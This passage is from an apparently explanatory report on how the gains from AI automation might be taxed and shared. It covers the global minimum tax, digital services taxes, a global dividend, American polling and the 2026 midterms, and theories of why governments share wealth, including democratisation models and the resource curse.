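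Countries can also punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel think such pressure works because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. In a fully automated economy, a haven with few people could still have a very large economy. Suppose a haven has 1% of the world's capital and its capital doubles every year, while capital elsewhere grows by 50%. After 16 years, the haven would have more than half of all capital and could threaten the countries that wanted to punish it.

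An agreement would therefore have to come early. Trammell and Patel say AI might help by detecting cheating sooner and making threats of punishment more credible, but they call this a tenuous hope.

### The global minimum tax

Governments have already agreed on one limit to tax competition. Large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country, under a deal negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. More than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

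If a company makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at only 5%, some government will collect another €10 million to bring the rate up to 15%. The low-tax country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can, and other countries can collect whatever remains. A low-tax country therefore gains little by charging less than 15%.

The rules exempt some profit, based on a company's payroll and physical assets. If the exemption were 5% of the value of a company's equipment, a data centre earning 5% a year on its equipment would owe no top-up tax, and one earning 20% would owe it on three quarters of its profit. The tax would therefore apply to a larger share of companies' profits if replacing all human labour raised the return on capital.

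The agreement has a large gap for AI companies. Since 1 January 2026, companies headquartered in the United States have been exempt from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits made outside their borders, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). They still owe the top-up tax a country charges on profits made within its borders. So Ireland can tax an American AI company's Irish profits at 15%, but it can't top up the tax on profits the company makes in a tax haven. The United States has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, with different rules.

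Ireland expects the minimum tax to raise €5 billion next year, roughly €900 per resident, and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). But the money goes first to the country where companies report their profits, which may not be where their customers live or where people have lost their jobs.

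The 15% minimum rate would also be too low for an economy without wages. If profits made up all of a country's income, a 15% tax would raise 15% of output, whereas American governments now collect about 25%. Countries could agree on a higher minimum, but they have had trouble keeping the United States in the current one.

### Taxes on digital sales

Some countries tax technology companies' local revenue instead. Ordinary corporate taxes generally apply only to companies with a physical presence in the country, according to EconoFact, while a digital services tax applies to what a company earns from a country's users even if it has no office there. Nineteen countries had such taxes in late 2025. The rate is 2% in Britain, 3% in France, Italy and Spain, and 5% in Austria. These five countries collected about $3.6 billion in 2025, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026)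 by CCIA, a technology lobby group that opposes the taxes. That is about $14 per resident.

Companies can't easily avoid a tax on revenue by moving profits around, but its burden depends on their profit margins. A 3% tax takes 6% of the profit of a company with a 50% margin, and 60% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. OpenAI would have to pay the tax even though it is losing money.

It is also unclear who ultimately pays a tax on revenue. EconoFact describes a company that can show one more advertisement at almost no cost. The tax does not change which price earns the company the most, so it has no reason to charge more, and its shareholders bear the tax. A carmaker, which has to pay for steel and labour for every car, would raise its price. AI companies are probably more like the carmaker, because each answer uses computing power. If so, a country that taxed their revenue would collect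 part of the money from its own citizens through higher prices.

American opposition has made these taxes risky. Canada repealed its 3% tax in March 2026 after Trump broke off trade talks over it (Bloomberg Tax, *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget*, 2026). India and Malaysia have also backed away from taxing American platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). In June, Trump threatened to impose an immediate 100% tariff on exports to the United States from any country with such a tax (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*).

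The European Union may go ahead anyway. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed a 3% tax across all 27 countries. It would cover revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and user data, according to The Business Times' *EU leaders’ chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026). This list doesn't include AI subscriptions, so the tax would need a wider base to capture much of the gains from AI. The European Commission estimates it would raise about €5 billion a year, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *الاتحاد الأوروبي يحيي مقترح ضريبة رقمية في مسعى للاتفاق على الميزانية المقبلة* (2026) reports. That is about €11 per EU resident.

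Every member country has to agree to the tax. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant. Ireland argues the tax would make Europe less competitive, but it also benefits from the present system, which taxes many American companies' profits in Ireland rather than where their users are. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said after a summit in late November that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*. But the leaders had not yet agreed on the budget the tax would help to fund.

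Wider agreements are further off. In October, countries asked the OECD to plan more work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, 2026). Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations (Tax Justice Network, *UN tax convention*, 2025). Some want it to require members to renegotiate their existing tax treaties (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*).

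### How poor countries have caught up

Trammell and Patel say that the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Poor countries can grow by importing machines and methods that already exist, while rich countries have to invent new ones. These imports raise output a lot because many people in poor countries work with very little equipment. A tailor's first sewing machine, for example, adds far more to output than the third.

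A simple formula shows why this attracts investment. Suppose output per person is the cube root of capital per person.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per person | 27 | 1 |
| Output per person | 3 | 1 |
| Return on additional capital | 4% | 33% |

Investors who can earn 33% instead of 4% have a strong reason to build factories in the poor country, and those factories raise wages there. In practice the difference in returns is smaller, because many poor countries also lack reliable courts, schools or electricity.

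The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this reason to invest in poor countries disappears when machines can replace workers. If each unit of capital produces 0.2 units of output a year without workers, it earns 20% in both countries, so investors no longer gain by moving it to the poor one. The rich country's machines produce 27 times as much per person, and if both countries reinvest the same share of their income, that ratio doesn't change.

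People in the poor country could still work as they do now. Restrepo's argument about workers on an island applies to them, so they need not become poorer in absolute terms if they keep their land and resources. But a country that pays for imported fuel by exporting clothes could be worse off. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, warns in *The Missing Institution* that companies may bring production home once machines cost less than even the lowest-paid workers.

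Natural resources would help only some countries. Trammell and Patel point out that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5% of world income. Resources within a country may also belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's.

If AI replaces only part of human work, investors would still need workers in poor countries. A factory that used AI would still need people to run it, and a nurse in a rural clinic could treat more patients if AI helped her make diagnoses. Customers in rich countries would have more money to spend on coffee, clothes and holidays, and migrants could send more of their wages home. Some countries would still lose, especially those that depend on call centres or outsourced programming. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of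 which only $1.7 trillion would go to developing countries other than China. Trade would bring only a small share of the gains to the countries where most people live.

### Income that goes to foreign owners

A country with many robots may still gain little if foreigners own them. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a country's residents receive only the fraction 1 − ζ of its capital income, where ζ is the fraction of its capital that foreigners own.

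Suppose foreigners own 70% of a country's capital. At first the country produces $100 billion a year, of which workers receive $60 billion. Residents get these wages and 30% of the remaining $40 billion, or $72 billion. Then machines replace all the workers, output doubles to $200 billion, and all of it goes to owners of capital. Residents now get 30% of that, or $60 billion. Their total income has fallen although their country produces twice as much, and sharing that income equally among them wouldn't make up the loss.

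The government could tax the $140 billion that goes to foreigners. If the owners kept their machines in the country, a 20% tax would raise $28 billion and leave residents better off than before. But since the owners wouldn't need local workers, they might move the machines to a country with lower taxes. If the country imports AI services from data centres abroad, it has no machines to tax and can tax only the customers or the seller's local revenue.

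Growiec and colleagues note that payments to foreign owners, like income that goes to autonomous AI systems, can reduce inequality within a country while making its people poorer.

While their people still earn wages, governments of poor countries could buy shares in foreign companies, as Norway does with its oil money, but they have far less to invest. A country of 50 million people with an average income of $2,000 could save 2% of its income, or $2 billion, each year. At a 7% return, the fund would hold about $550 per person after ten years. Paying out 5% of that would give each person about $28 a year.

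### A global dividend

Yelizarova therefore proposes a fund that would pay a regular income to people everywhere, starting with the poorest communities. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it would pay each of the world's 8 billion people about $150. If the money went only to the poorest billion, each would get $1,200 a year, or about $3.30 a day, which is more than many of them live on now. If AI raised world output tenfold, 1% would pay everyone $1,500 a year.

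She considers several groups that might pay:

- AI companies could promise a share of their profits, as in the Windfall Clause. She thinks the original version is too weak, because companies can move, hide or reinvest profits.
- The fund could own shares in AI companies and their suppliers, which would give it a stronger legal claim. It would have to get them early and guess which firms would profit.
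- Companies that replaced many workers could pay into the fund as a condition of using advanced AI. AI providers would have to enforce this on their own customers, and a provider that didn't could win business from the others.
- Governments could tax the gains and pass on part of the money.

Only governments can force anyone to pay, and there is no world government to force countries to contribute. A US contribution of 1% of output would cost about $900 per American, nearly as much as the whole dividend the Sanders bill promises them. Congress could stop the payments at any time, and the people abroad who lost them would have no vote in American elections.

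The precedents Yelizarova gives mostly involve sharing within one community. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, which makes them more secure than Alaska's. Czechoslovakia and Russia both gave their citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and she attributes Czechoslovakia's better results to a more stable economy and a campaign to explain the scheme. The Cherokee and Czechoslovak cases are useful for designing a dividend, but neither included payments to foreigners.

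Her international example is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, where 44 countries set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank after a depression and during a world war. It supports her view that crises can make governments agree to things they had thought impossible. But both institutions mainly lend to governments and expect repayment.

The European Union may be a better guide, since it moves money from richer to poorer countries every year and has courts that can enforce its rules. Its members' national contributions come to about 0.8% of their combined income, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and much of that money returns to the countries that paid it. Even so, Germany, the largest net contributor, wants a smaller budget. A global fund would require a similar share of income from voters who have much less in common with the recipients.

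Poor countries might do better to bargain for a share of AI's gains than to wait for one. Yelizarova suggests that if AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, the public could ask for an income in return. Governments could similarly ask for shares in exchange for access to their minerals or markets. Governments will have the most to offer while AI companies still need foreign customers and workers. If AI replaces nearly all human labour, a country with no scarce minerals and no wages to spend will have very little to trade.

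## Whether voters and legislatures are acting now

A government will tax AI or share out its profits only if enough people want that, vote accordingly and elect politicians who can pass a law. By December 2026 American voters were wary of AI and had elected a Congress more critical of the industry, but Congress had passed no tax, fund or payment designed to share the gains from AI. While most people still have jobs, workers who fear automation don't reliably ask for redistribution, and even when voters support it, a president or a minority of senators can block it.

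### How workers voted after earlier automation

Studies of earlier automation in rich democracies found that exposed workers tended to move not towards parties that offered to replace lost income, but towards right-wing populist parties, which often don't favour larger benefits. Generous welfare states did little to prevent this. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reviews these studies, including work by Gingrich (2019) and Kurer (2020), and tests a possible explanation.

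A job gives people company, pride and standing as well as pay, and a benefit replaces only the pay. Jacobs writes the income T* that would persuade someone to give up a job as

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

where M is the person's pay, N_W and N_NW are the non-monetary value of life with and without the job, and α is the value of an extra dollar. Suppose a typesetter earns $50,000, and the company and pride he would lose by leaving are worth $10,000 a year to him. He would need $60,000 to leave willingly, so a benefit equal to his full pay would still leave him worse off.

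Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. He asked workers whether they would quit their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. Slightly more than half would quit for 80% of their pay and about 75% for full pay, but 20% refused even 120%. The refusal rate was similar among low, middle and high earners.

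These answers support the explanation, but only for a minority of workers. Most people said that money would suffice if there was enough of it. Actual benefits rarely come close to full pay, so compensation may have failed to hold back populism partly because it was too small.

Jacobs found that workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them within ten years were no more likely to favour a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. In Britain, where the survey included more political questions, those who felt threatened and valued work mainly for the social contact were slightly more supportive of redistribution.

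Many people who expect AI to take their job don't seem to resent it. Among those who valued work mainly for purpose, companionship or status, around half thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry. People who expected AI to harm their industry as a whole were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics, especially if they valued work for more than the money.

The survey can't show what causes what, because anxious people may both distrust politics and expect the worst from AI. It also measures fears about the future, whereas the earlier studies covered automation already under way, so the populist pattern could still appear if AI takes many jobs.

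### What Americans tell pollsters

Support for sharing AI wealth looks broad in the United States. Verasight polled 1,690 adults for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) on 18 and 19 June, just as Senator Sanders introduced his bill. It asked whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the half told that "a Senator" had proposed this and 64% among the half told that Bernie Sanders had.

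With about 850 people in each half, a gap of five points could be chance. Even when Sanders was named, 48% of Republicans were in favour, according to a separate summary by Verasight (2026).

The question's omissions may matter more than the senator's name. Respondents had to choose support or opposition, with no "not sure" option. When the same survey offered such an option on other AI policy questions, at least a third of respondents chose it. The question also left out possible costs, such as lower investment or falling share prices, and the word "tax", although Newsday (2026) describes the bill as a tax. Fewer than a quarter of respondents strongly supported the idea. Verasight did not ask about ordinary taxes on AI companies.

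Wording affects answers about jobs too. In the same survey, 87% were very or somewhat concerned about "AI leading to job loss", but only 49% felt some or a great deal of anxiety about AI's implications for "employment and job security". The second question also offered "a little anxiety", which 25% chose, and people may have thought the question was about their own job. Only a quarter of respondents thought AI companies had made their personal finances worse, while 63% saw no effect. Most Americans therefore seem to expect losses they haven't yet felt.

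Other polls find similar fears about jobs, but their results on AI as a whole are less consistent. Brookings averages several surveys and finds that about three quarters of adults fear job losses. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, though answers vary by age group and how the question is framed. In Verasight's survey, only 41% agreed that AI was having a positive effect on society.

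### AI in the 2026 midterms

Opinions like these affect policy mainly when they change votes. In the spring of 2026 there was little sign of that. The political economist Andrew Hall, in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, cites an April Fox News poll that asked Americans to name the most important issue in their own words, and at most 1% named AI. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, reports that by November, 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

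Concern grew during the year, but the two questions aren't comparable. Someone who would never bring up AI may still say it matters if a pollster asks about it. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so it would count a voter angry about her electricity bill together with one who had lost her job.

Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements that accused Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies.

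The most direct votes on AI concerned data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Keeping out a data centre spares a town the noise and the strain on its power supply, but it doesn't give residents a share of AI's profits.

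Two rival campaign groups spent heavily on the elections. The figures below come from NDTV Profit and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation of AI | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by September |
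| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups also largely stayed out of the general election. Bores, who designed the AI Dividend, lost his primary, but the campaign against him led OpenAI's employees to protest and Brockman to drop plans to give another $25 million.

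Spending by technology billionaires did not overcome the national swing to Democrats. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. The swing was so broad that it is hard to say how much AI contributed to it.

People who profit from AI paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, which fought over safety rules rather than who should get the industry's profits. No comparable group spent money on behalf of voters who wanted a wealth fund. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* warns that as investment in AI becomes more concentrated, the industry has more to gain from shaping regulation in its favour.

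### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats are five votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. They are also about 12 senators and 30 House members short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Congress can pass tax changes with a simple Senate majority under a special budget procedure, but the president can veto those too. Until January 2029, an AI tax or fund will need either President Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. A deal is possible, given Trump's interest in public stakes.

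*Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees have made AI and data centres a priority. One target is bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. Cutting it back would raise money from data centres sooner, but would not by itself pay anyone a dividend.

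According to the National Law Review article, hearings will probably come first, and children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chance of becoming law. Democrats disagree among themselves about how to tax AI. They could attach some measures to spending or defence bills that Congress has to pass, which would make it politically harder for the president to veto them.

Some governments also depend on the AI boom for revenue. Walters reports that California's income tax receipts are well above forecast because its tax system relies on the rich, and that the next governor needs receipts to stay high to balance the budget. The legislature's budget analyst has warned that a crash would probably force spending cuts or tax rises within a couple of years. California already shares in the gains through its existing taxes, but this gives its politicians a reason to avoid anything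 that might end the boom.

### What has become law

The table lists the main American measures by their progress as of early December 2026. The entries for individual states come from the survey Brookings published in June.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump Accounts for children | Law |
| Illinois ban on using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals | Law |
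| Rules in California and other states that require human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance | Law |
| Local restrictions on data centres | Passed in 43 cities |
| Sanders's AI wealth fund | Bill introduced |
| Tax on AI tokens to fund jobs | Bill introduced |
| New York taxes or subsidy cuts for companies that replace workers | Bills introduced |
| New Jersey right to retraining | Bills introduced |
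| Bores's AI Dividend and OpenAI's 5% stakes | Proposals only |

Of the measures that have passed, only Trump Accounts give people a claim on company profits, and Congress created them in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with AI. The state laws protect particular jobs. The Illinois law, for example, protects the work and wages of college teachers but does nothing for translators.

In June, Brookings described Washington as mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs. One reason may be that the workers with most to lose are poorly organised. Just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

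In South Korea, a union helped bring the sharing of AI's gains to the government's attention. Workers at Samsung Electronics, a large chipmaker, planned an 18-day strike in 2026 and suspended it after officials intervened at the last minute. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, then said the benefits of AI "must also go to the public". Bae expects more such disputes as AI creates more very large companies. His remarks are a statement of intent and have no legal force, and a strike threat works only while the company needs its workers.

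Denmark protected displaced workers long before AI. Employers can hire and fire easily, while the state pays generous benefits and helps people find new work. Among workers in the four countries Jacobs surveyed, Danes were the least afraid of losing their jobs to AI. They may be optimistic for other reasons, but the result fits the idea that a good safety net can reduce fear of AI without any law aimed at AI. If AI replaced all human workers, it would still reduce the taxes on work that fund this safety net.

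### Gradual and sudden job losses

Hall predicts that a full backlash, with demands for specific and punitive policies, will begin if unemployment rises by two percentage points, from September's 4.2% to just over 6%, and the public blames AI. He admits the threshold is arbitrary. He based it on estimates that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point shift in the vote would have been enough to reverse the 2024 result.

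Those estimates come from periods when output and employment mostly rose and fell together. If AI made output grow while jobs disappeared, people whose shares were rising sharply might not punish the government. The midterms suggest that AI can become an election issue well before Hall's threshold, though the measures voters themselves passed were about data centres rather than income.

Job losses can also change the votes of people who are still employed. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy partly by how people like themselves are doing. A teacher with a secure job may vote differently if her son can't find his first job.

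A sudden loss of jobs is more likely to bring a quick response than a gradual one. Congress has repeatedly extended unemployment benefits in emergencies, and the New Deal, the American welfare and jobs programmes of the 1930s, came during the Depression, under pressure from strikes and populist movements. After the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, Hall thinks political adjustment took most of a century. But the Depression also hurt the financial elite, whereas in an AI boom the richest people would get richer and could spend more on resisting new taxes.

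Gradual job losses may not show up in the unemployment rate, the figure that politicians watch most closely. In a town with 96 people in work and 4 looking for it, the rate is 4%. If five workers lose their jobs and look for new ones, the rate jumps to 9%. If the same five retire early instead, the rate is 4 out of 95, or 4.2%. In a survey that Hall cites, economists forecast that even with rapid progress in AI, unemployment would be only 6% in 2030 and in 2050, but they expect a considerably larger fall in the share of people who work or look for work.

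The pace at which AI replaces workers also affects how many voters want payments at any one time. A majority would gain directly if most households had lost their wages, but if only a tenth of workers have lost their income, they need political support from people who would be paying for the benefits. Gradual replacement could leave those who lose their income in a minority for decades, with each new group too small to win an election by itself.

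Legislatures may respond quickly but badly. Hall expects frightened legislators to turn to whatever ideas are available, such as bans on using AI in whole industries or taxes on all computing power. He doubts that AI companies can prevent this by designing a fair settlement themselves, because the public would treat it as an opening offer. Verasight's results support him, since 43% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

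Hall wants governments and AI companies to improve the data on job losses now and agree on payments that start automatically when losses reach a set level. If the trigger counted people who had stopped looking for work, as the one in Bores's plan does, it could respond to slow losses as well as fast ones. But Congress would have to pass such a plan before the losses came, when few voters would yet know they needed it.

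## Whether governments would keep sharing once workers are not needed

Even if Congress passed a payment in time, any later Congress could repeal it, including after most people had stopped working. For now, rulers need people's work, taxes, military service or consent, which gives citizens leverage. If AI replaced nearly all human labour, citizens could lose much of this leverage, and governments might stop sharing the gains when most people had nothing else to live on.

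### What rulers need people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) discusses how citizens contribute to a state by paying taxes, staffing the security forces and running the legal system. A government that relies on wage taxes gains from schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people earn more. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and judges can refuse to jail a president's opponents. If AI generated the revenue and did these jobs too, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker.

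Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites supported public education and health care partly because production needed skilled, healthy workers. If production no longer needed workers, he thinks, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and might dismantle public schools and pensions. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

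In his most extreme example, a rich family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then cook, clean and farm the family's land. The family buys and sells almost nothing, so a government has almost no wages, profits or sales to tax. That would be a serious problem for the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood favour, though a government could still tax the land and the robots.

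But rulers can need people's work without giving them much for it. Landowners needed the people they enslaved, and used violence to make them work. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work and survive the consequences.

### Democracy as a promise that is hard to break

In the nineteenth century, many Western elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did this to prevent revolution, because nobody would have believed a mere promise of future redistribution.

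Their model works roughly like an imaginary village where eight poor people earn $20,000 a year each, and two rich people earn $120,000 each and make all the decisions. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally they get a chance. A revolt would permanently destroy half of the village's income and leave the rest to the eight. If the poor had the vote, they would tax all incomes at 40% and share the proceeds equally among the ten. At any higher rate, people would move their work to where it could not be taxed.

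| What happens | Average yearly income of a poor villager |
|---|---|
| The rich share nothing | $20,000 |
| The rich pay the tax only when a revolt threatens, one year in ten | about $21,000 |
| The poor revolt | $25,000 |
| The rich pay the tax only when a revolt threatens, eight years in ten | about $26,000 |
| The poor get the vote | $28,000 |

Suppose a revolt becomes possible one year in ten. The rich offer money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes, so the offer is worth less to them than a revolt. The rich then offer the vote, which lets the poor set taxes even in years when no revolt is possible. The poor accept because the vote is worth $28,000 to them and a revolt is worth $25,000. The rich keep $88,000 each, whereas a revolt would have left them with nothing.

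Democracy is less likely when the poor are consistently well organised. If they can threaten a revolt in eight years out of ten, they can rely on the rich to keep paying them, so the rich can prevent a revolt without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes how the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to attract.

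### How well the theory fits history

British politicians said openly that they feared revolution. When Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in London's Hyde Park shortly before the reform of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War also took place in that period.

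*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tested whether fear of revolution led to wider voting rights in European countries between 1820 and 1938. Aidt and Jensen couldn't measure fear directly, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, which would have alarmed elites and encouraged rebels at home. One additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major voting reform, equivalent to a 10% chance of reform rising to about 16%.

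Countries that were about to reform anyway might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen control for income, education, war and other possible causes. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the wider literature and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He gives more weight to governments' need for mass armies and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments were asking ordinary men to risk their lives. Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that war led to reform. For the future of democracy, it may not matter much which explanation is best, because AI could make rebels easier to defeat and also replace both soldiers and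 workers.

### When strikes and revolts lose force

The production formulas from earlier sections show how much a strike could reduce output. Suppose half the workers strike in the case with 100 units of AI for each unit of human work. If people and AI are complements, as in the trip by foot and bus, output falls by half. If they are perfect substitutes, it falls by only 0.5%, which the owners might not notice.

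Cheap repression would also make revolts less effective. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, the rich compare the cost of a crackdown with everything they would lose under democracy. Each rich villager would lose $32,000 a year, which is worth $640,000 today if a dollar next year counts for 95 cents now. The rich would grant the vote only if a crackdown cost each of them more than that. It could well cost that much if soldiers deserted, which drones would not do.

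AI already helps governments control protest. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest.

Full automation might also make revolution more rewarding. Robots could keep producing no matter who owned them, so the rebels might capture an intact economy instead of a half-ruined one. But they would gain nothing if the robots still obeyed the old owners, so the result of a revolt could depend more on who controlled the software than on how many people joined.

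The original model also assumes that people who get the vote can't lose it. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped this assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), where the rich can overthrow a democracy and have more reason to do so in unequal countries, because poor voters there choose higher taxes. Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

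In this later model, the rich also hesitate because a coup disrupts the economy and costs them income. An automated economy could be far more unequal than Argentina was, and its robots would keep working through a coup.

### The intelligence curse

Some countries already get much of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares an automated economy to these states. Despite their natural wealth, they often have worse government and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse".

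Drago and Laine attribute the curse to incentives. A government that taxes people's work collects more if it builds schools, roads and fair courts, whereas one that sells oil needs wells, pipelines and guards, and gains no revenue from better schools. If AI companies came to provide most tax revenue, rich countries would have the same incentive to neglect their people. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would see a rise in the company share towards those oil shares as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

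*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that governments funded by AI would have even less reason to invest in their people than oil states do under the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run the wells and serve in the army, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do all the work and wouldn't run out.

Drago and Laine also think competition between countries would discourage governments from sharing, because one that paid a basic income could fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. They use the history of weapons to show how technology can change who has power. A small elite of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield when weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce. Armies of ordinary men could be armed once iron, which was plentiful, replaced it, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that economic inequality then fell.

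Competition between countries may be a weaker threat to sharing than they suggest. If output per person grew tenfold, paying everyone $20,000 a year would take only 2.2% of output. A country could afford that without falling far behind its rivals, except in a very close arms race. The more serious danger is that rulers would have no need to pay, even though they could afford to.

### What oil has done to democracy

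Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known statistical case that oil harms democracy. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10 and allowing for differences such as income. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

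Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past, including the years before they relied on oil. They found that oil and minerals did not make countries more dictatorial in the long run, and might even have made them slightly more democratic.

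Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that by studying such a long period, Haber and Menaldo had missed a change in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after that change. If they are right, the danger comes mainly from money that goes straight to the government. A sovereign wealth fund that owned AI companies could pose the same danger, because it would also give the government an income that didn't depend on its citizens.

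This debate is largely about whether oil keeps dictatorships in power, but Americans and Europeans have more reason to ask whether it destroys existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, when it found oil in the 1960s.

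Norway's example is encouraging because it shows that a democracy can handle a large unearned income. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so it isn't evidence that democracy can last when nobody needs its citizens' work.

Oil has had very different results even among dictatorships. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, is therefore wrong to list Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

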